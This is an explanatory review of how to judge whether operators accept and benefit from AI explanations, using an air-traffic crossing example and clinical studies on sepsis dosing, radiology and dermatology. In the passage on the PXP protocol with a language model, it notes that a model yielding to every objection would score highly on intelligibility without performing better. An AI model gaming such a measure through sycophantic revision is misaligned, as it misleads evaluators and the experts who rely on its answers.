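Disagreement was associated with low scores. Of the turns in which someone disagreed, 59% came from dialogues that scored 1 and 2% from dialogues that scored 5. An explainee who disagrees may have misunderstood, but the scale combined understanding with satisfaction, so someone who fully understood the explanation and thought it was wrong could also have received a low score. The controller who wants 9 miles would probably receive a low score too.

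A controlled experiment gives better evidence that interaction helps. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, recruited 200 members of the public online to learn how a model classified people by income. Participants first judged ten cases using their own intuition. They then studied ten more with the model's predictions and explanations, and after each one predicted how the model would classify a slightly altered version. Finally, they predicted the model's answers for the original ten cases without help.

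One group received all the explanations for a case at once in a report. The other chose questions from a list and read the answers in a chat window. The group that chose its questions understood the model significantly better (p < 0.004).

This experiment tested understanding much as Walton's examination would, by having people make predictions. It is therefore more convincing than a study in which people only rate their own understanding. Correct predictions show some grasp of what would change the model's answer, though they don't prove that someone can say why the model gave it.

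It is less clear that the benefit came from dialogue. The questions were fixed in advance, and the system did not adapt its answers to the person or ask anything back. Participants in the chat group may have learned more because they could pick what they wanted to know, or because they had less to read at once. If so, two or three buttons on a controller's display, such as "Why not 10?" and "What speed?", could offer much the same benefit without a conversation.

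Neither study tested operators under time pressure. Mindlin and colleagues cite earlier work in which interactive explanations improved people's understanding but took longer and left them less satisfied. Someone learning about an income model can take the extra time, but the controller in the crossing example had to start the turn before she could say that she understood it.

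## What counts as accepting an explanation

People rarely end a conversation by saying they have understood. They nod, say "right", or get on with the job, as the controller does when she breaks off at 67 seconds to give the pilot the 15-degree turn. Linguists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to interpret such responses, and they use "accept" to mean different things.

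### Enough understanding for the purpose

Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, argue that people in conversation try to establish, for each utterance, a shared belief that the listener has understood it well enough for their current purposes. They call this grounding. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, divide it into a presentation phase, in which one person says something, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of believing they understand it.

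In this theory, accepting an utterance means showing that you have understood it, which you can do while disagreeing. In one recorded conversation, a speaker asks whether the other person knew that their mother had been drinking. The other replies that they don't think she had been drinking at all. The reply disputes the claim but shows that the other person understood the question.

Clark and Brennan list four states a listener can be in after an utterance: she didn't notice it, noticed it but didn't hear it correctly, heard it correctly but didn't understand it, or understood it. The same applies to text on a controller's screen. A log that records only what the software displayed can't show which state the controller was in.

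Clark and Brennan say that people usually look for positive evidence that a listener has understood, rather than assuming it unless she objects. The evidence may be an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", a reply that makes sense, or the listener's unbroken attention. How much evidence people want depends on what they are doing. When British directory enquiries gave out telephone numbers, customers repeated them back more than 70% of the time. Pilots read back a controller's instructions for much the same reason.

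Two people in one conversation can also set different standards. A father teaching a game to his five-year-old may keep checking long after the boy thinks he has understood. The boy's standard can be much lower than Walton's, which requires the explainee to show her understanding in an examination.

The evidence a listener gives also depends on how much effort or disruption it involves. Saying "okay" in a face-to-face conversation takes almost no effort, but typing it can interrupt the other person. To acknowledge a line of text, a controller has to take her eyes or hand off something else, so she will probably acknowledge explanations less often on a screen than she would to a colleague, even when she has understood them.

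### Acceptance by default

Walker (1996), in *Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue by Default Rules of Inference*, uses "accept" in a stronger sense. Accepting an assertion means believing it, and accepting a proposal means intending to carry it out. An advisory is a proposal and its explanation is an assertion, so a controller can accept one without accepting the other.

Walker studied 55 conversations from a radio programme that gave callers financial advice. She set aside plain replies such as "I agree" and asked how a speaker can infer acceptance from anything else. In her model, a speaker makes five assumptions: that the listener is paying attention, has heard correctly, has understood what was meant, has drawn the intended inference, and accepts it. At first these are only hypotheses. The listener's response can raise each one to a default, which holds unless something contradicts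 it, or to the strongest level, which requires evidence in the listener's own words.

| Listener's response | Assumptions raised to the strongest level |
|---|---|
| "Uh huh" | Attention |
| Repeating the words | Attention and hearing |
| Paraphrasing | Attention, hearing and understanding |
| Stating what follows | Attention, hearing, understanding and inference |
| Moving on to something else | None |

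The right-hand column doesn't list acceptance because, whichever of these responses a listener gives, her acceptance is still only assumed by default. Even working out what follows from a claim shows only that she understands it. Walker also treats a conclusion as no stronger than its weakest assumption.

By default, the lack of an objection is a sign of acceptance, but only if two conditions hold. The listener must have had a chance to react, normally straight after the speaker finishes. Both people must also be following a rule that whoever notices a conflict between their beliefs says so as soon as possible.

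Objections can be easy to miss. If one person says "There's a man in the garage" and the other replies "There's something in the garage", the reply is consistent with the claim but rejects it. Walker suggests that listeners recognize such rejections partly because the reply replaces the most important part of what the speaker said. If the software proposes a 15-degree turn and the controller answers "20 degrees", she likewise rejects the proposal by replacing the angle, although she keeps the aircraft and the direction.

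Walker found only 31 rejections in the recordings, of which 12 were rejections of proposals, and she classified them herself. She acknowledges that the classification needs testing on a larger collection. Her callers had phoned in for advice and had the adviser's full attention, so they had the opportunity and a reason to object.

### Premises and beliefs

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished acceptance from belief. He held that believing something means being disposed to feel that it is true, which we can't directly control. Accepting it means adopting it as a premise when deciding what to do or think, which we can choose to do. For the trial, a lawyer can accept that her client is innocent while privately doubting it.

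Similarly, a controller who suspects that the software's figure of 480 knots is a little high may still use it to plan the turn if she has nothing better. A controller can also believe a reason without using it, as the one who wants 9 miles does with the explanation of the 15-degree turn.

Cohen's distinction suits operators because their work often requires them to act on information they only half believe. But it is hard to tell which premises they used, because an observer sees only the turn, and the same turn can follow from quite different premises.

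### Reasons to trust the advice

Bodlović, Lewiński and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Dialogues and Digital Medicine*, argue that a doctor who questions a diagnostic system typically wants justification rather than understanding. In their example, a 32-year-old woman has dark urine, a high fever and a dry cough. The system attributes these to an autoimmune anaemia associated with a respiratory infection. The doctor asks why it couldn't be acute leukaemia, which also explains those symptoms. The system answers that leukaemia would not explain two of the blood results, while the anaemia explains everything.

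The conversation starts as an explanation of the symptoms, but the doctor is now asking for an argument that the diagnosis is right. The system's answer succeeds as an argument if it gives her good reason to diagnose anaemia rather than leukaemia.

Bodlović and colleagues give two main reasons for not making understanding the goal. First, they take understanding to include the ability to reason correctly about similar cases, but some of those cases are useless to the doctor. She doesn't need to know, for example, what the system would have said if the patient had once been a drug addict. Second, understanding may be too easy to achieve. On some philosophical accounts, people can understand something through a false theory, but a doctor needs a true diagnosis.

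They allow that similar cases sometimes matter. If the doctor can't say how the diagnosis would change without the high fever, she may be unable to judge the evidence about this patient. In the end, they treat both justification and understanding as means to an accurate diagnosis.

The argument is strongest for a single patient. It is weaker for an operator who may take advice from the same system hundreds of times, because what she learns about one case can help her with the next. A controller whose northbound aircraft is making 480 knots can still benefit from knowing what the system would have advised at 430, because she will then know what to do when a pilot reports a headwind an hour later.

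### Four possible replies

*A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) describes PXP, a protocol designed to avoid guessing at what anyone understands. Two agents, each a person or a machine, exchange messages about a case. Each message contains a prediction, an explanation and a tag that shows how the sender responds to the other agent's last message.

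The tag depends on two comparisons. MATCH is true if the two agents' predictions are the same or close enough, and AGREE is true if their explanations agree. Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol*, summarize the rules as follows:

| | Explanations agree | Explanations disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictions match** | RATIFY | REVISE or REFUTE |
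| **Predictions differ** | REVISE or REFUTE | REJECT |

Where there are two options, an agent that can revise its own model sends REVISE, and one that can't sends REFUTE.

A session is one-way intelligible for an agent if that agent sends at least one RATIFY or REVISE and never sends REJECT. It is two-way intelligible if this is true of both agents. Suppose the software sends "15 degrees, because it is the smallest turn that meets the minimum", and the controller's own answer is "25 degrees, because I want 9 miles". Both the turns and the reasons differ, so she sends REJECT, and the session counts as not intelligible for her even though she understood the software.

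*One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera, 2022), an earlier paper from the same group, took almost the opposite view of disagreement. It proposed that if a person refutes a machine's explanation, the explanation must have been intelligible to that person. The paper retells a story about a chess program that played one endgame from an enormous table of stored moves. International Masters could not beat it and wanted to know its strategy, but the only answer available was that the move was in the table, which gave them nothing to refute.

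Baskar and colleagues keep this principle as one of six axioms but leave REFUTE out of their definition of intelligibility. They point out that someone who refutes a mathematical proof may have found a bad step or may not have followed the proof, and the tag would be REFUTE in both cases.

One of Baskar and colleagues' own examples shows the drawback of this caution. A radiologist assessed a system's explanations for 30 chest X-rays. In one case, the system ruled out Covid partly because cloudiness in the lungs was unlikely, and the radiologist answered that it had missed a cloudy area in the upper right lung. Baskar and colleagues tag 17 of the assessments RATIFY, 11 REFUTE and 2 REJECT, and count only the 17 as intelligible. But the radiologist gave a clarification in all 11 refuted cases, which is better evidence of understanding an explanation than simply approving it.

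Refutation can also improve the machine. PEIRS, an early system for interpreting laboratory results, showed a pathologist the rules behind each conclusion and changed them when the pathologist objected. It grew from about 200 rules to 950 in about 120 working days. These exchanges count as two-way intelligible because the machine revises its explanation and the pathologist then ratifies it. A controller who objects to an advisory and goes back to her traffic never ratifies a revision.

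### The protocol with a language model

Mestha and colleagues built a version of PXP and tested it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model. The model diagnosed X-rays or proposed ways to synthesize drug molecules, with up to ten messages per case. For the X-rays, a database of experts' diagnoses and reports stood in for the human. For the molecules, a chemist on the research team judged the proposals in one run, and two chemists with different backgrounds judged them in separate runs. Each run had 20 sessions, and the X-ray figures are medians from five runs.

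| Sessions out of 20 | X-rays, database | Molecules, team's chemist | Molecules, chemist with more computing expertise | Molecules, chemist with more chemical expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligible for the human side | 19 | 18 | 19 | 17 |
| Intelligible for the model | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Two-way intelligible | 19 | 18 | 19 | 17 |
| Human side only ratified or revised, and revised at least once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
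| Model only ratified or revised, and revised at least once | 15 | 10 | 8 | 11 |

The first column is a good reason to read "intelligible" as a technical term, because a database cannot understand an X-ray report. The program compared the model's diagnosis with the stored one, and a second language model judged whether the two reports were consistent. In the nineteen intelligible sessions, then, the model's answers came to agree with the database's.

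The other columns are more informative because they involve real chemists, but many of the chemists' ratifications may show only that the two sides agreed from the start. In the run with the team's chemist, 8 of the 20 sessions ended in agreement within three exchanges. Another 7 reached agreement after some refutation and revision, which is better evidence that the two sides were responding to each other.

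The last two rows suggest that the model changed its position more often than the chemists did. Some chemists may still have changed their minds, because the fourth row would not include a chemist who first refuted an answer and later revised her own.

The model's revisions were not always improvements either. In the X-ray runs, it could revise an answer only if the revision raised its accuracy on a separate set of cases. Mestha and colleagues dropped this check in the runs with the two chemists, and found that the model could count as finding a chemist's reply intelligible without performing any better. A model that gives in to every objection would score very well on this measure.

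The less expert of the two chemists had more intelligible sessions. Mestha and colleagues attribute this to chance, since the model can propose very different methods for the same molecule. It is also possible that someone who knows less chemistry finds less to object to, but two people are too few to tell.

### Four responses from the controller

In the crossing example, the controller could respond to the 15-degree advisory and its explanation in any of these ways:

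- She issues the 15-degree turn and says nothing.
- She asks why, gets the explanation, and then issues the 15-degree turn.
- She turns the aircraft 20 degrees instead, without comment.
- She refuses, saying that the reason is clear but she wants 9 miles.

The operator carries out the advice in the first two responses, changes it in the third and rejects it in the fourth. The table shows what each theory implies about the explanation.

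| Test of the explanation | Issues 15° in silence | Asks why, then issues 15° | Issues 20° instead | Refuses, saying the reason is clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding: has she shown that she understands it? | No | Yes, on weak evidence | No | Yes |
| Walker: can we presume that she believes it? | Only if she was free to object | Yes, by default | Doubtful | Yes, by default |
| Cohen: did she use it as a premise? | Unknown | Probably | Depends on why she chose 20° | No |
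| Justification: did it convince her that the advice was right? | Unknown | Probably | No | No |
| PXP: was the session intelligible for her? | She sent no tag | Yes, if she agrees with the reason | Depends on the tolerance and her reason | No |

The theories come closest to agreeing about the second response, in which she wanted a reason, got one and went ahead. But she might have issued the turn because she ran out of time. If the answer appeared one second before the deadline, her response is really the same as the first.

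The third response is the hardest to interpret, because a 5-degree change can come from opposite attitudes to the explanation. If she knows that the northbound aircraft is making only 430 knots, she has used the software's rule and corrected one of its facts. If she agrees that the aircraft is making 480 knots but wants at least 8 miles, she has accepted the facts and rejected the rule. MAHALO's graded responses would record a "nudge" in both cases.

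Walker's default is doubtful for the same reason. By choosing 20 degrees, the controller may be implying that 15 would not meet the minimum, which contradicts the explanation. If she only wants more room, she does not dispute that the explanation is true.

PXP also requires a designer to decide how close two turns must be to count as a match. Suppose an operator isn't willing to revise her answer. If a difference of 5 degrees counts as a match, her tag is RATIFY when she agrees with the machine's reason and REFUTE when she doesn't. If it doesn't count, her tag is REFUTE when she agrees and REJECT when she doesn't. Changing a setting in the software can therefore change her tag, and of these four cases, the session is intelligible only when the tag is RATIFY.

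The fourth response shows most clearly where the theories differ. She says the reason is clear, which is enough for grounding. Walker's default also holds, because she objected to the proposal, not to the claim that 15 degrees is the smallest turn that meets the minimum. But she didn't base her decision on that claim, and it didn't convince her that the advice was right. These verdicts are compatible because they concern different things, namely understanding, belief, use and persuasion.

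PXP's classification is harder to defend, because it labels the session unintelligible for an operator who has just said she understood and could probably prove it. Mestha's version delays REJECT until the agents have exchanged a set number of messages, so the operator's first tag would be REFUTE, but a session in which she only refutes is also unintelligible for her. PXP is better at detecting whether two agents reach agreement than whether one has understood the other.

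### Silence under a deadline

A busy operator is most likely to give the first response. When she issues the 15-degree turn without comment, she has normally accepted the advice, because she based her instruction on it.

The one exception is that she may have settled on 15 degrees before the advisory appeared, in which case she carried out her own plan and the advisory happened to match it. An observer can't tell from the instruction alone whether this happened. If she neither speaks nor acts, that doesn't count as accepting even the advice, because she may not have seen it.

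The controller's compliance doesn't establish that she also accepted the explanation. In an ordinary conversation, Walker's default would let us infer that she did, because the explanation was on her screen, she didn't object, and she did what it supported. But a deadline undermines both conditions for that inference. She may have had no chance to react, because she was talking to another pilot when the text appeared. Even if she read it and disagreed, she had good reason not to say so, because her duty was to keep the aircraft apart and correcting the software could wait.

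A deadline can make silence weaker evidence that controllers accept an explanation. Suppose 100 controllers carry out an advisory, and half of them think its explanation is wrong. With time to spare, 45 of those 50 say so. That leaves 55 silent controllers, of whom 50, or 91%, accept the explanation. Under a deadline, only 5 of the 50 speak up, so 95 controllers are silent and 53% of them accept it. That is barely higher than the 50% of all controllers who accept it, and the share would be lower still if some of the silent controllers had never read the explanation.

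The controller's silence does not show that she accepted the explanation, even if grounding seems to suggest that it does. Grounding requires only enough understanding for current purposes, and she understood "15 degrees right" well enough to turn the aircraft. But she could have done that without the explanation. Her unit may also want her to know when the software is likely to be wrong, and her silence is no evidence that she understood anything that would help her with that.

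Baskar and colleagues had the same problem with ACUITY, a tool that security experts use to detect cyber-attacks. An expert can correct the tool's explanation several times and then type "none" to finish. When Baskar and colleagues translated two recorded sessions into PXP, they let the final "none" stand for either RATIFY or REFUTE. They count the sessions as two-way intelligible only if the expert meant to ratify, which the word "none" doesn't show.

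Silence under a deadline therefore usually counts as accepting the advice, but not as accepting or rejecting the explanation. A default response could still be useful if the software treated it as provisional and someone asked the controller about it after her shift. She might say that she had read the explanation and agreed with it, or that she had never noticed the explanation.

Until someone asks her about the explanation, the log should record only that she took the advice. If a headwind later brings the two aircraft within 5 miles of each other, investigators who read "explanation accepted" could believe she had agreed that 15 degrees was enough, when she may never have read the explanation.

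## Whether accepted explanations lead to better decisions

If a unit asks its controllers after each shift and they confirm that they read and accepted the explanations, the unit learns that the explanations were convincing, but not whether they led to better decisions. Explanations can make bad advice more convincing as well as good advice.

### Two explanations compared

A hypothetical system gives 100 advisories, 90 of them sound and 10 unsound. One group of operators receives them with explanation A, and a similar group with explanation B.

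| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound advisories accepted, out of 90 | 88 | 85 |
| Unsound advisories accepted, out of 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Acceptance rate | 97% | 88% |
| Right decisions, out of 100 | 89 | 92 |

A decision is right if the operator accepts a sound advisory or refuses an unsound one. Operators accept more advisories with explanation A, but they also make three more mistakes. They would have done slightly better by accepting every advisory unread, which gives 90 right decisions.

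*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. With explanation A, operators accept 9 of the 10 unsound advisories and reject 2 of the 90 sound ones. With explanation B, they accept 3 unsound advisories and reject 5 sound ones. This difference is hard to see in the acceptance rate because most of the advisories are sound. Operators who made no mistakes would accept 90% of the advisories, which is less than the group with explanation A accepts.

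Counting right decisions treats following a wrong advisory and refusing a good one as equally bad. In the earlier reading example, following a wrong advisory did 100 units of harm and refusing a good one did 20. With those figures, the mistakes made with explanation A do 940 units of harm and those made with B do 400. A would be the better explanation only if refusing a good advisory did more than twice as much harm as following a wrong one.

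The count also assumes that an operator who refuses bad advice then makes a better decision. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) imagine two people who classify images, one with 80% accuracy on their own and the other with 50%. Both get advice from an AI that is right only 10% of the time, and both can always tell when it is right. They rely on it equally well, but the first reaches 82% accuracy and the second only 55%. Fok and Weld therefore recommend measuring the quality of the final decisions.

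Fok and Weld also object to judging reliance by outcomes. Suppose two controllers accept the same 15-degree turn on the same data, and an unreported headwind slows the aircraft in only one case. Judged by outcome, only one controller over-relied on the software, although neither could have known about the headwind. They would instead ask whether each controller had reason to expect the software to do better than she would. That is fairer to the controllers, but a unit that wants to know whether its explanations expose missing wind reports still has to count the turns that went wrong.

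### Prescribing in intensive care

Hospital experiments come closer to measuring whether accepted explanations improve decisions than the air traffic studies, which mostly recorded ratings and acceptance. Several concern sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that can damage the organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluid and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but nobody knows the best dose for a particular patient.

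In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) gave 86 intensive-care doctors a series of patient records and asked them to set two doses for the next hour. For some patients, the doctors saw only the record. For others, they also saw either the doses other doctors had given similar patients or an AI system's suggested doses, with or without an explanation.

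The AI's suggestion shifted doctors' fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 millilitres an hour without an explanation and 85 with one. Vasopressor doses shifted by the same amount either way. Doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 out of 5, and these ratings did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice.

A better explanation might have had more effect. The system sorted patients into 750 groups and suggested doses for each group. Its explanation listed the five features in which the patient most resembled the group's average, so doctors could see why the patient belonged in the group but not why the dose suited the group. Some doctors also said the features did not seem physiologically plausible. Because sepsis has no agreed correct dose, Nagendran and colleagues could measure how much the doctors changed their doses but not whether the changes were improvements.

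### Unsafe advice on a simulated ward

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, avoided that problem by inventing advice that most specialists would consider unsafe. Thirty-eight doctors each treated six patients in a simulated ward, with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher who played the nurse. The advised doses were safe for four patients and far too high or too low for the other two. The doctors chose doses, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choices. They also rated their agreement with the advice and said whether they would stop it if a machine were about to carry it out.

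The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe advice and 29% of the safe advice. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice, but that figure includes doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion. With the 83% and 29% rates, doctors would have stopped about 8 of the 10 unsound advisories in the example above and 26 of the 90 sound ones. Those 26 refusals would count as under-reliance, although in sepsis a doctor's own dose may be as good as the AI's.

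Every recommendation came with four explanations:

- how much better the system rated its advice than the alternatives
- how the system expected the dose to affect the patient's risk of death
- the five most important inputs
- the three most influential cases from its training data

All the doctors saw these explanations, so the experiment can't show whether they helped anyone catch the unsafe advice.

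*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 19 doctors whose gaze the equipment managed to record. Their eyes rested on the AI's screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. The average for an explanation was 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, which was not a significant difference, though 19 doctors may have been too few to detect one. Doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but their ratings of each type did not match how much they had looked at it.

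Festor and colleagues also report that the doctors did not look back at the patient's chart or monitor more often after seeing unsafe advice. They probably recognized an extreme dose on sight, as Klein's fire commanders recognized a type of fire. The 15-degree turn in the headwind case is a harder test because it doesn't look extreme.

### Advice that doctors adapted

People can also make good use of poor advice in ways that acceptance rates don't show. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 critical-care physicians up to six difficult cases each. Five experts had rated every possible treatment in advance, so this experiment did have a standard for good decisions. It compared ways of presenting advice and did not test explanations.

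Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose one of the top-rated options 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for unaided physicians. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). If the physicians who saw a recommendation had always followed it, they would have chosen a top-rated option only 31.8% of the time.

The physicians chose exactly what the AI recommended in only 26.8% of these decisions. In many of the other decisions they nudged the advice, in MAHALO's terms, by choosing a neighbouring plan, for example by keeping the fluid dose and changing the vasopressors. Compared with unaided physicians, they chose neighbouring plans less often when the advice was good and tended to choose them more often when it was poor.

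The recommendation seems to have helped partly by making some physicians think again. One reported spending more time on the patient because it felt as if "someone else was watching over me". But few physicians made such comments, and the group was no less likely to copy advice exactly when it was bad.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the AI's answer. Their main example is a maze. If an AI says only that a route to the exit exists, a person has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If it also draws the route, she can check in a few seconds whether the line crosses a wall. She can then accept correct answers quickly and spend her effort where the AI is wrong.

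They support the argument with 29 results from earlier studies. In 24 cases, the explanation did not let people check the AI's answer, usually because it only showed which inputs had influenced the AI. In 21 of these, people working with the AI did not do better than both the person alone and the AI alone. In the other three they did, but so did people who saw the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation. In all five cases where the explanation made checking possible, people working with the AI did better than either alone.

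The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known, and the five successes came from quizzes and a maze. A later result from medicine is consistent with their argument but doesn't prove it. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own and 87.7% with an AI's prediction. Adding a map of the areas that had influenced the AI raised their accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

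In the crossing example, "this is the smallest turn that meets the minimum" contains two claims. The controller can check that 15 degrees leaves more than 5 miles by measuring it on her display. To check that no smaller turn would be enough, she also needs to see that 10 degrees leaves 4.4 miles. Fok and Weld make a similar prediction about finding the nearest of three exits from a maze. They expect that drawing the route to one exit would not help much, but drawing the shortest route to each exit would.

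Both distances assume that the northbound aircraft is making 480 knots, so checking them won't reveal the headwind unless the display also shows that speed.

For a single decision, Fok and Weld think being able to check the answer matters more than whether the explanation faithfully describes how the program reached it. If a program looked up a standard 15-degree turn but displays the correct distances, the controller can still verify that the turn is safe. They accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system can do.

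Many decisions have no correct answer to check against. A judge cannot verify a prediction that someone will reoffend, and an intensive-care doctor cannot verify that a dose is the best one. The controller can check that a turn leaves 6.6 miles of separation, but she cannot determine by measurement whether she should want 9.

Clinicians may look for a way to check advice even when they don't look at its explanation. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who used TREWS, a system that warns of sepsis, at an American hospital. None of them fully understood how it worked, and some wrongly thought it compared measurements with fixed limits. They did not expect knowing the reasoning behind a particular alert to change their decisions, and they had little time to look at which inputs had mattered. They valued being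 able to check an alert by examining the patient.

The developers delayed each alert until the patient showed a sign of organ damage, which made the alert easier for clinicians to confirm at the bedside. An earlier alert would leave more time for treatment, but the clinician might find nothing to confirm it.

Over two years at five hospitals, clinicians recorded assessments of 89% of the system's 31,591 alerts. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they assessed, so accepting every alert would have been a mistake. The interviews show what clinicians believed about their decisions, but Henry and colleagues did not test whether a different explanation would have changed those decisions.

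### Explanations written by language models

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against Fok and Weld. In the study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone, and three other groups saw different kinds of output from GPT-4, an older language model.

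| What the radiologists saw | How often the AI was right | Gain over working alone | Followed the AI when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for its first choice | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

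Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw little or no explanation (p = 0.040), even though this kind of explanation doesn't prove the diagnosis. Fok and Weld could reply that radiologists can partly check the reasoning by comparing each step with the scan.

However, the AI also gave that group correct advice in one more case out of 20, which could account for much of the gain. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this statistically and still found an advantage. But when they looked only at cases where all three versions were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this comparison excludes the cases where the AI's help made the most difference.

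Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the AI's errors. The last column of the table offers little support for this, since radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often with and without the reasoning. The comparison is rough because the AI did not make the same mistakes in each version. The clearest effect was harmful, as radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis far more often when it came first in the list of five.

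*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested whether citations help doctors check a language model's answers. In the study, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions, then saw a model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

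| | A source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The physicians had good reason to pay attention to the sources. On questions that three physicians had assessed, the AI was right 92.9% of the time when at least two of them found a supporting source, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

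They were checking whether the answer followed from the source, which is close to checking whether an explanation is valid. Even when an answer does follow from a guideline, the guideline may not fit the patient.

There were few wrong answers. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supportive sources at random, so questions with a misleading source may have been harder. Every physician saw the sources, so the overall gain may have come from the AI's answers alone.

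Expertise may offer some protection against an AI's mistakes. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin diagnosis in which explanations, including some by language models, made lay people more likely to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its errors. It also concludes from earlier clinical research that nearly every type of explanation affects how much weight clinicians give to advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

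### What each measure can show

Researchers have used at least six measures of whether an explanation works, and they can give different verdicts on the same display.

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | Whether operators like a tool and expect to use it | Whether they read the explanations or decided better |
| Agreement ratings | Whether operators think the advice or its reason is right | Whether it is right, or whether they would act on it |
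| Response time | How much time an explanation costs | Whether a quick answer comes from recognition or carelessness |
| Acceptance rate | How often operators take the advice | Whether the advice was sound, or what they thought of the reason |
| Appropriate reliance | Whether operators take sound advice and refuse unsound advice | Whether the explanation was what guided them |
| Tested understanding | Whether operators can predict what the system will do | Whether they use that knowledge under pressure |

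Questionnaires have been the least reliable way to judge whether explanations improve decisions. Doctors' ratings of how useful explanations were did not match their prescriptions in one experiment or their eye movements in another. Ratings still matter to a unit choosing a tool, because controllers may switch off a display they dislike.

Appropriate reliance is the closest measure of what an operator's employer wants to know, but a single score for it can mislead too. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the score rose from 61.8% with the AI's overall advice to 66.9% when people also saw separate advice for each type of data and an explanation. As with explanations alone, people followed more advice but were no better at judging it. About two-thirds of the advice they overrode was correct, so anything that made them override less was likely to raise the score. Researchers can avoid this problem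 by reporting acceptance of sound and unsound advice separately. Those rates are 98% and 90% for explanation A, and 94% and 30% for explanation B.

These measures show the effect of an explanation only when there is a suitable comparison. Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020), in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, recommend comparing people who have the machine's output and its explanation with people who have the output alone. Results for the person alone and the machine alone put the difference in context. Explanation B led to 92 right decisions, two more than the system would make alone. But if operators with only the output made 93, B would have reduced the number of right decisions.

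Researchers can also test whether people use an explanation by scrambling it so that it no longer makes sense. If people's decisions stay the same, they were probably not relying on the explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which researchers shuffled the reasons for the AI's suggested dose in ten cases without telling the doctors. Nagendran and colleagues recount an earlier experiment outside medicine in which people moved further towards an AI's answer when it came with an explanation, whether the explanation was good or poor.

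The main practical obstacle to testing whether explanations improve decisions is that good systems rarely give unsound advice. Suppose an explanation reduces acceptance of unsound advice from 50% to 30%. By a standard calculation, researchers need about 90 unsound advisories in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 5% of advisories are unsound, each group would need to receive about 1,800 advisories in total.

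Experimenters therefore include more bad advice than operators see at work. On the simulated ward, a third of the advice was unsafe, and doctors who notice that many errors may become unusually suspicious. An air traffic unit with regular simulator training could instead include one or two bad advisories in each session, show explanations to half the controllers, and combine the results over a year.
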